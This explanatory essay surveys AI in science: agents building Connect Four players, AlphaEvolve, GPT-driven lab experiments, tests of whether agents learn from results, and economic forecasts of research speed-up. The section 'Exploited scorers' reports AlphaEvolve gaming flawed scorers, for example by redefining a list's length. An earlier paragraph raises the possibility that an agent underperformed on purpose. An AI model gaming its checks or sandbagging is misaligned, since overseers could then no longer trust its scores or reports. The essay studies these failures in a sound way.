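In ERA and AlphaEvolve, ordinary software manages the search and the language model only writes code. Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan (2026) tested whether agents could manage a small machine-learning project by themselves. Each agent had three hours and one consumer graphics card to build a Connect Four player using AlphaZero's method. It had to program the game, the network, the tree search and the self-play, and leave enough time for the training to work. Four agents had eight trials each.

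In Connect Four, the first player can always force a win, and a program called a solver can work out the best move in any position. In seven of its eight trials, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a player that beat the solver when moving first. This is a demanding test, because a single serious mistake would have let the solver draw or win.

With only eight trials, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. A win also tests only the positions that arise in that game, so a program could beat the solver and still play badly in other positions.

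Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan point out that AlphaZero's method was already known. The agents had to implement it correctly, which is hard to do in three hours, but they didn't have to invent it. The researchers also acknowledge that Connect Four is a small game. AlphaZero needed far more computing power for chess. Solvers already play Connect Four perfectly, so the new programs weren't needed.

One of the four agents used much less time than it was allowed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An agent might stop early because it wrongly believes it has finished or because it is deliberately holding back. In either case, its score would understate what it could do.

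Still, the model started with an empty folder and built a complete specialist tool, including the trained network. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models have since overtaken that model. An agent that can do this could save a scientist a lot of work whenever a known method would solve the problem and only the programming remains.

### Exploited scorers

Novikov and colleagues write that automatic scoring lets AlphaEvolve avoid any incorrect suggestions from the language model. That is true only if the scorer has no flaws. If one proposal in 1,000 exploits a flaw, the chance of getting at least one such proposal in 1,000 attempts is again 63%. Such a proposal can also score higher than any legitimate one, and the search will then keep it and build on it.

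In practice, systems like AlphaEvolve often exploit flaws in the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one experiment, the scorer measured the length of a list, and AlphaEvolve wrote a new kind of list with a different definition of length. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

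A scorer can have subtle flaws even when a mathematician writes it. Suppose a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere. A program can't test infinitely many points, so the scorer tests a few thousand, and the search finds a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues encountered exploits of this type.

A scorer can also be correct and still fail to guide the search. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with six cuts and then stalled, because every failed attempt at five got the same score, however close it was. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges with five cuts would reward the closer attempts, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all, so the search might pursue near misses that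 never lead to a complete solution. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search explore near misses while still favouring complete solutions.

The mathematicians spent their time on decisions like this one. An AI assistant did most of the programming, drafting the problem statement, starting program and scorer from a plain-English description. A second AI checked the draft for known loopholes. The drafts often had mistakes or omissions, and new exploits still appeared during the runs. Participants learned to start with short experiments, inspect AlphaEvolve's output, fix the scorer, and commit to a run of several days only when the results looked legitimate.

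The best general protection is a second test that is kept out of the search, as CASP does for protein predictions. To see what happens without one, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored solutions to programming-contest problems on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems: their public scores rose without a matching gain on the private tests. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite improving its public score.

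### What the next AlphaFold would need

A specialist tool needs training data, a scorer, an architecture (the design of the network or program), and a problem worth solving. Agents have supplied some of these, but never all four.

| | AlphaFold 2 | ERA's single-cell programs | The Connect Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | laboratories, over decades | laboratories | the agents' programs, through self-play |
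| Scorer | measured structures and CASP | an existing benchmark | the rules of the game |
| Architecture | DeepMind's researchers | ERA, largely from published methods | the agents, following AlphaZero |
| Choice of problem | people | people | people |

Agents can generate their own data for games and much of mathematics, but most of biology still needs laboratory measurements.

Agents have written scorers by turning a person's description into code. Deciding what the scorer should measure is much harder, and code can't supply true answers that must come from a laboratory. An existing AI model could be used as the scorer instead, but *AI for Biologists* (2026) warns that when a biological model is used to grade an agent's answers during training, the agent learns that model's errors. For example, an agent trying to improve on AlphaFold would score lower for correcting AlphaFold's mistakes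 if AlphaFold were the scorer.

Agents have contributed most to the architecture. ERA's best work combined published methods. This approach could take it quite far, since AlphaFold's developers also built on existing ideas, such as comparing related sequences. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, 1,000 candidates take 100,000 hours, and testing a new design for a large network could take far more than 100 hours. Small trial versions would take less time, but the design that performs best at a small scale may not do so at full size.

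Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising predictive models, which is most of what ERA does, from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. AlphaFold is also a predictive model. It predicts where atoms go without explaining how a protein folds, and Aygün and colleagues list protein structure prediction as an example of the software ERA is meant to write. By 2018, structure prediction already had a public archive of data and a trusted contest, so it was the sort of problem one could give to a system like ERA. It is hard to test whether a modern agent could have found AlphaFold's design from what people knew then, because the agent's language model was almost certainly trained on text about AlphaFold.

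People chose the problem in every study described here. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve could eventually help people choose by trying large numbers of conjectures and flagging the ones it struggles with. Mathematicians would then know more about which problems are hard, though they would still have to decide which are worth solving. Protein structure prediction was a good choice because biologists in many fields could use the answers, and none of the scorers in these studies measured how widely useful an answer would be.

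## What has been found when AI also directs the experiments?

Language models that planned laboratory experiments have found a cheaper recipe for making proteins, better conditions for a reaction used in drug research, and a new way to join two common molecular building blocks. In each case people set the goal, prepared the materials and fixed much of what went wrong. It is unclear how much the models learned from the results they received.

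Robots were running experiments for AI years before ChatGPT appeared. Ross King, now at Chalmers University of Technology, built a robot scientist called Adam and later another, Eve, for drug discovery. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites A-Lab, which combined robots, databases and machine learning to make inorganic materials, as a sign that a closed experimental loop takes far more than a language model. Coscientist, a GPT-4 system from 2023, planned and carried out two well-known kinds of reaction, according to Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions*. Newer projects use models to look for things chemists and biologists don't already know.

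### A cheaper recipe for proteins

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. The mixture contains DNA, cell extract and many other ingredients, and their amounts strongly affect how much protein it makes. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 search for a cheaper mixture, as Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI announced the work in February 2026.

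GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, with 78 recipes repeated four times each. Software rejected any plate that the laboratory couldn't run. Robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow of a fluorescent test protein. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. The team ran six steps:

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
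|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no results or example recipes |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | better DNA and cell extract, internet access, data-analysis software, and a paper on the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | little besides the results of Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | a marking scheme, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

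Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes for these steps, though the counts for the individual steps add up to 28,008. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes in six months.

GPT-5's best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. For the old record and the new one, that is

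$$\frac{1676}{2.4} \approx 698 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1283}{3.04} \approx 422$$

Some of this saving didn't come from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every reaction. GPT-5 could change only the other ingredients. It found mixtures that gave a high yield with less extract, but Ginkgo also improved its extract and DNA partway through. The 27% gain in yield is relative to the figure that the old recipe's inventors published from their own laboratory. Running the old recipe with Ginkgo's new materials would have shown how much of that gain was due to GPT-5.

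GPT-5's background knowledge was useful. Before the model had seen the paper on the previous record, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that had made that record possible.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots, bought the new ingredients, and adjusted stock solutions after reading in GPT-5's notes that repeated measurements disagreed. They also repeated the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those runs. The recipe is tuned to one protein and one kind of container. When the team tried another of its top recipes on twelve different proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard test.

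Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 specified more than the wells could hold. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in every well. The error rate was this low largely because the software check screened out flawed designs. To allow for designs that failed the check, the team had to generate twice as many as it needed.

### Ten thousand coupling reactions

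Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another, a kind of bond common in medicines. It works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which chemists would like to use because many cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics contain the sulfonamide group. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked on this problem with Maria, a chemistry AI connected to a robotic laboratory at the company Molecule.one.

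Scientists wrote prompts asking GPT-5.4 whether a given strategy could improve a given type of reaction. The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four from the top of the list. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* shows that chemists also shortened the list and made suggestions between phases, so their judgement shaped the proposals before any experiment began.

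One of the four proposals was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria turned it into laboratory instructions, which chemists corrected slightly. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison.

In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report 10,080 reactions in two rounds. They paired each of 12 sulfonamides with each of 8 boronic acids (the molecules that supply the carbon atom). In the first round, they tested all 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions, covering ten oxidants. TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly helped. Most of the others had no benefit or lowered the yield, often because they destroyed the boronic acid.

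The second round varied the amount of TEMPO, the copper and other conditions. The best conditions raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. That is still low, but the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, so chemists could make many more of the combinations in useful amounts. A cheaper compound related to TEMPO worked nearly as well.

Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand on a larger scale. TEMPO improved the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. Nine of the boronic acids in these tests were new to the project, so the benefit extended beyond the molecules the team had used to find the best conditions. But with one boronic acid, TEMPO cut the amount of product by about three-quarters.

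The chemists who developed the reaction had tried the additive TEMPO themselves, but it only occasionally worked better than air, so they dropped it, and hardly anyone returned to it. GPT-5.4 revived it for a class of molecules where it made a difference. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and their assessments supported OpenAI's view that the result was new. No independent laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI published it in June 2026. Of the other three proposals, two worked in Molecule.one's laboratory and one failed.

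### A mistake in nearly 384 experiments

Molecule.one ran a similar project with Google's Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. The goal was a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and links two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond, all in one container. *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, a UA.News article based on a TechCrunch report, explains well what went wrong.

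The system had an idea and a detailed plan within three days. Maria set the conditions for 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran the experiments, but the nitrogen didn't come off as expected. After further checks, the chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand.

One experiment that happened to leave out the problematic ingredient worked. Working with Gemini and Maria, the chemists planned a new series that replaced this ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the final round, six of seven one-pot reactions succeeded. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole project took 31 days and lists a preprint written with Google DeepMind.

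A robotic laboratory can still succeed after making the same mistake hundreds of times, and in this case the one exception was enough to rescue the project. The chemists, rather than the machines, diagnosed the problem, using additional tests that weren't part of the original plan. The system also made errors in interpreting the papers it cited.

Molecule.one claims that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. The company sells Maria, so the claim needs an independent test. If the claim is right, that is a good reason to pair a generalist model with a specialist when predicting reactions.

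### Yeast and liver tissue

King's group at Chalmers has updated the robot Eve with language models and automated reasoning, as Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The researchers gave the system the genome of baker's yeast, information about its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system then chose questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its account of the yeast. People remain responsible for research priorities, ethical oversight and judging what a result means for biology more broadly.

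This system relies less on the language model's reasoning than the chemistry projects do. According to *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), language models often struggle with logical structure, so the researchers guide them with learned logical rules, a fixed vocabulary and limits on what the laboratory can do. Automated equipment grows the cells and measures the small molecules in them. The research appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Wik's announcement doesn't name any of the discoveries or give the number of experiments. The work is therefore better evidence that such a loop can run than that it makes important discoveries.

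Google's Co-Scientist covers less of the loop. Its AI agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses, and people do the laboratory work. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes a result published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Researchers at Stanford's medical school used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue. It led them to vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. In tests on organoids (small pieces of lab-grown, liver-like tissue), vorinostat reduced one effect of TGFβ, a signalling protein involved in scarring, by 91%.

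The 91% refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, not to the amount of scarring removed. Organoids also can't show whether the drug would help a patient. But because vorinostat is already approved for cancer, doctors know a good deal about its safety, which makes it a practical candidate for further testing.

Another system, Robin, goes further than Co-Scientist's ranking of ideas. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Robin proposes experiments, interprets the biological data and updates its hypotheses. The review warns that such systems can invent references and produce plausible hypotheses with no experimental support.

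### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to the New York Times, the group says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If so, Claude may have been working from unpublished results other scientists had given it. The enzyme system would still be real, but the episode would be much weaker evidence that an AI can find something new in biology. The group's account alone doesn't establish that Claude used what it had received. To settle that, someone would have to compare the group's messages with the material Claude had when it made its contribution.

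The same problem could arise wherever scientists use a commercial model for unpublished work. Mathematicians can check the public record to see whether anyone had already solved an Erdős conjecture, but people who announce an AI discovery may not know that a laboratory's unpublished findings exist.

### Do the agents learn from results?

An agent could make good suggestions in every round of an experiment because it already knows a lot about the subject, without learning anything from the previous round. To test whether agents learn from their results, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave some agents the true results and others the same results shuffled, so that each candidate came with another candidate's outcome. An agent that learns from its results should do worse when they are shuffled.

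In the main test, the agent had to find genes that change a particular property of a cell when scientists switch them off. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The researchers looked up the outcomes in existing datasets, so no new laboratory work was necessary. Each dataset covers more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 count as hits. An agent that picked its 640 genes at random would therefore expect to find at most about

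$$640 \times \frac{\text{hits in the dataset}}{18{,}000}$$

The strongest model in the published results was Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Averaged over five runs, the agent found 265 hits across the five datasets when given true results and 270 when given shuffled ones. It did much better than chance on three datasets, so its knowledge of genes was useful, but the outcomes of its own experiments seem to have added nothing.

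Perhaps the outcomes simply contained nothing useful for choosing the next genes. To check, Gupta and colleagues ran two standard statistical methods on the same tasks. One of them, linear UCB, describes each gene by a list of numbers *x*, taken here from inside a language model, and scores it by

$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta} + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}$$

The first term predicts the gene's outcome from the results so far. The second is larger for genes unlike those already tested, and the constant α sets how much the method favours such genes. After each round, the method updates θ̂ and *A* with the new results, so it always uses them to choose the next genes.

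Linear UCB found more hits than agents built on two small open models in eight of ten comparisons. The other classical method, a Gaussian process, found 148 hits on the IL2 dataset, where the agents found 39 and 33. On at least some datasets, the results contained useful information that the agents missed. The Gaussian process did worse than one of the agents on three of the five datasets, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in saying that the classical methods won consistently.

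In another setup, the language model used its knowledge to name a few promising candidates, and a simple program searched systematically for the most similar ones to fill the rest of each batch. This combination matched or beat the classical methods across the tests.

The models are old, and the agents had no tools. A current agent with a computer could run linear UCB itself, much as it might call AlphaFold. But tools may not be enough. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied in April 2026 could run tools, yet in 68% of the records they ignored evidence they had gathered. The shuffling test is more reliable because it measures what the agent achieves and doesn't depend on another model's reading of its notes. It would be worth repeating with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

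In the newer Ginkgo project, GPT-5's recipes improved from each step to the next, but people also kept changing the materials and information it had. The fairest comparison is between Steps 3 and 4, when people changed these little. Cost fell and yield rose, which suggests that GPT-5 learned something. However, Step 4 tested about 1,000 more recipes than Step 3, and the best recipe in a larger batch tends to be better even if the designer has learned nothing. Giving GPT-5 shuffled results for a few plates would have distinguished learning from the effect of batch size.

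The second round of the coupling project followed more clearly from the first. It dropped nine oxidants and concentrated on the one that had worked. But any chemist would have done the same, because it stood out on a chart of ten. Learning from thousands of recipes that differ slightly in a dozen ingredients is much harder.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites a 2025 *Nature Communications* study that compared agents on designing, operating and analysing experiments. How well a model answered questions about a field did not reliably predict how well it worked in the laboratory, so a high score on a science exam is a poor reason to let a model run experiments.

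### Why a laboratory teaches slowly

In the 2026 preprint *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues explain why AI has had an easier time in mathematics than in biology. A mathematical search can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each one almost immediately, at negligible cost. A biological test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question.

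The Ginkgo project had one of the best feedback systems in biology, yet GPT-5 completed only six steps in six months. By comparison, AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs in a single search.

The measurements were also noisy. After the team had improved its stock solutions, repeated tests of the same recipe typically varied by about 17%. If each recipe has *n* repeats and independent errors with a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty in the difference between two recipes is

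$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With σ at 17% and four repeats of each recipe, the uncertainty in the difference between two recipes is 12%, so a recipe that was really 10% better could easily look worse. Reducing the uncertainty to 5% would make a 10% improvement clear, but would take about 23 repeats of each recipe. The laboratory could then test only about a sixth as many recipes. Proofs checked in Lean don't need repeats, because the result is the same every time.

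Noise also tends to inflate the top result. The best measurement among thousands of recipes is likely to come from a good recipe that also got a lucky reading, so a top recipe needs a second test. Ginkgo's team did retest its best recipes, but to see how they performed in containers that let in more oxygen.

The cause of a failed experiment may be hard to identify. When the first reactions with Gemini failed, the idea might have been bad, the conditions unsuitable or the ingredients contaminated. The cause turned out to be an incompatibility that took chemists more work to find. By contrast, a failed computer program usually produces an error message or a wrong answer that an agent can examine at once.

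Zitnik argues that agents will need to reason over days to months and learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Training on laboratory results might help, and Smith and colleagues think their nearly 150,000 data points are enough for reinforcement learning. But those data cover one kind of reaction, mostly with one test protein, so a model trained on them might not be better at learning from a different experiment.

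Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI keeps checking its hypotheses against the results as they come in and records which hypothesis led to each result. This record would make it much easier to see whether an agent revised its hypothesis after a failed experiment or kept it.

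## How much faster could science go, and what would limit it?

If AI did all the design work in a research project instantly, the project would still take as long as its experiments. A ten-year project with six years of experiments and trials would finish about 1.7 times faster. Larger gains would require faster or fewer experiments. The measured effects so far are modest. AlphaFold has shifted research towards less-studied proteins, but economists have found no rise in early-stage drug research on those proteins.

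### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors helps only with the part of a program that can use them. If a share *p* of a job's original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Take a ten-year project with four years of design followed by six of experiments and trials:

| Change | Design | Experiments and trials | Total | Speed-up |
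|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Design 100 times faster | 2 weeks | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.7 |
| Experiments and trials twice as fast | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Both | 2 weeks | 3 years | 3.04 years | 3.3 |

Once a 100-fold speedup has cut design to two weeks, speeding it up further would gain almost nothing. A 1,000-fold speedup would save only another 13 days.

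The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another and that each involves as much work as before, but neither has to be true. If the six years consist of six one-year rounds of experiments, and better predictions make three of them unnecessary, the experiments take three years in total, even though each round still takes a year.

### More successes from the same projects

AI can also raise output without shortening any project. Suppose a company has *N* projects under way, each takes *T* years, and a share *q* of them succeed. The number of successes per year is

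$$\frac{Nq}{T}$$

A company that runs 100 ten-year drug projects at a time, with one in ten succeeding, gets an average of one new drug a year. If better candidates raise the success rate to two in ten, it gets two a year. Patients benefit from the additional drugs, but each drug still takes ten years to develop, so those that would have succeeded anyway reach patients no sooner.

A higher success rate saves time if scientists test candidates one after another and stop at the first that works. If each candidate has a 2% chance of working, they need 50 tests on average, and at 10% they need 10. A laboratory that tests 96 candidates on a single plate gets all its results at once, so a higher success rate mostly gives it more working candidates to choose from.

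### What economists assume

Economists disagree about AI and science largely because they start from different assumptions about what will stay difficult. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers:

$$\omega = \frac{\dot{A}/A}{S}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in the stock of ideas divided by the number of scientists, and finds that it had been falling in every field examined. If 1,000 scientists once increased the stock by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, productivity has halved. On that view, a one-off doubling of productivity from AI would only reverse the most recent halving.

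This is a demanding standard, because it counts productivity as constant only if a fixed number of scientists keeps the stock growing at the same percentage rate. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, point out that each scientist could be adding more ideas than before while the measure falls, and give semiconductors as an example. They keep the measure but divide it into four parts:

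$$\omega = \alpha\beta\gamma\delta$$

Here α is how productive a team is at finding questions, β at combining existing knowledge into an idea, and δ at running tests. The remaining term, γ, is the chance that a tested design works. AlphaFold and similar tools mainly help with design.

Agrawal and colleagues treat research as a search through combinations of ideas. A stock of *A* ideas allows 2^*A* − 1 combinations, or more than a million for 20 ideas. A team can consider only a tiny fraction of these, so a tool that picks out promising ones could be very valuable.

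In this formula, a 100-fold increase in γ raises output per scientist 100-fold, whereas Amdahl's law gave a speedup of only 1.7 times when design became 100 times faster. The results differ because faster design doesn't reduce the number of tests the laboratory has to run, while a higher γ means that each success takes fewer tests and so fewer scientists. But γ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If one design in ten already works, γ can improve at most tenfold.

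The model assumes that the number of combinations a team can search grows only in proportion to the stock of ideas, which keeps growth steady. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately exclude explosive growth, which models of this kind can easily produce. We therefore can't use their model to judge whether AI would cause it.

The other is that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match for about ten years. They illustrate this with the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In March 2026 they expected people to stay ahead of AI across the wide range of tasks where human judgement excels. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, have since weakened that example, although choosing a good research question is a different skill from solving these puzzles.

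Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones assume that production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. As AI makes some of them cheap, the tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of the cost and set the pace for everything else. Charles Jones has since put a number on this, which Agrawal and colleagues report. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, roughly a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same figure, since

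$$\frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = 1.5$$

In Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, automation leaves output 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. These figures are for the whole economy, and science could speed up by more or less. They also depend on some tasks staying slow. Jones has separately considered what would happen if machines could produce ideas themselves, using growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment.

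Daron Acemoglu's estimate is even lower, with AI raising GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. He leaves out any change to the process of science because he thinks a large one is unlikely in that time, so his figure is not evidence that AI won't transform research.

### The compressed 21st century

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He predicted that "powerful AI" would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Among other things, this could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan.

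Amodei's argument rests on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that biology produces about one major new tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing, and that these account for more than half of all progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

- The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
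- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.
- Successful projects often had little money or support, so he doubts that resources were the main obstacle.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of copies of an AI could pursue many at once.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. During those 25 years, scientists also had to run experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria. Some of the delay was surely a failure to make connections, but hindsight makes it easy to overestimate how much.

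Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human institutions, and the laws of physics. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI and research by quoting that question.

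Even a tenfold speed-up is demanding. To achieve it, the ten-year project in the table would have to finish in one year, including experiments and trials that now take six. Amodei accepted this and thought about a year from start to finish was possible for a drug. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The usual formula for the size of a trial supports him:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

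Here *n* is the number of patients in each group, Δ is the average difference the drug makes, and σ is how much patients vary. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional threshold. Each group needs 1,600 patients if the drug's effect is a tenth of σ, but only 64 if it is half of σ.

A smaller trial is quicker to fill, but patients still have to wait for the drug to take effect. Amodei's main example was the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. Those trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might take years to show an effect, however large. Amodei saw the same problem with ageing and hoped scientists would find early biological signs that a treatment was working.

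The forecast can't be judged yet, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Amodei defined powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The models of autumn 2026 meet parts of that definition, particularly in mathematics, but people still had to rescue the laboratory projects those models worked on.

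### Why drugs take so long

Developing a drug, from discovery to launch, takes more than a decade. R&D World cites a Deloitte estimate that the average cost was $2.67 billion in 2025. It also quotes Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-design company Cradle, saying that a single experiment costs hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars and that feedback takes weeks to months. Cradle sells software for choosing which proteins to test, so he has some reason to stress the cost of testing them. But the delays he describes fit the Ginkgo project, in which GPT-5 completed six steps in six months.

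Data is also scarce. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section of the main protein database, had 575,503 entries in June 2026, but only about a fifth had experimental evidence at the protein level. There is even less data to guide the design of proteins unlike any in nature.

The clearest gains so far have been in paperwork. Novo Nordisk's clinical study reports used to take a team of writers weeks, and AI now drafts them in minutes. But cutting even 12 weeks from a ten-year project shortens it by only about 2%.

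In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth quotes a comparison of AI to extra motorway lanes that lead to the same tollbooth. The comparison fits the Novo Nordisk example well, but it is an incomplete argument against Amodei, who expects AI to produce drugs that pass through the tollbooth more quickly.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold offers the best chance to measure what happens when AI makes one step of research take almost no effort. DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021, so researchers can compare protein science before and after. Robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole is limited, according to a report by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025).

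Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after predicted structures became available, even though a single protein can cost $100,000 or more. Structural biologists now often use a predicted structure as a starting template when they interpret their measurements. Hill and Stein note that continuing the experiments may not be the best use of money, since scientists with secure jobs may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

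Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot had an experimental structure. AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins, so the study used them as a comparison group for the other 92%. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the comparison group.

A relative increase doesn't have to mean more research. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on unsolved proteins and 100 on the others. If papers on unsolved proteins rise to 120 while the others stay at 100, the relative increase is 20%. If they rise to 110 while the others fall to 92, the relative increase is still about 20%, but the total has grown by only two papers. Hill and Stein's result is strong evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists study, but much weaker evidence that it made protein science faster.

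Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early-stage drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein. The estimates are noisy and cover only three years, and drug companies often keep such tests private. They suggest that scientists need to do more basic research on these proteins before using them as drug targets. That would be the kind of bottleneck Aghion and his co-authors described.

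*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a preprint by Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), examined 245,396 experimental protein structures. It counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously deposited one for a similar protein, allowing a year for work already under way. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

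Sun and colleagues found that the trend levelled off mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were confident, which suggests that AlphaFold caused the change rather than coincided with it. They also found that papers citing AlphaFold covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers. That comparison is less convincing, because researchers studying an unfamiliar protein have more need of a prediction.

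Hill and Stein cite another 2026 study that seems to show the opposite. In it, Qian found that structural biologists had moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those in little demand among other researchers. Both findings could be right. A confident prediction may be all anyone needs for an obscure protein, but it may make a difficult experiment on a more important one worth attempting.

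The evidence on who benefits is also mixed. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities. But according to Hill and Stein, a 2026 study by Yu found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the citation gap between them and their colleagues.

### More papers on fewer topics?

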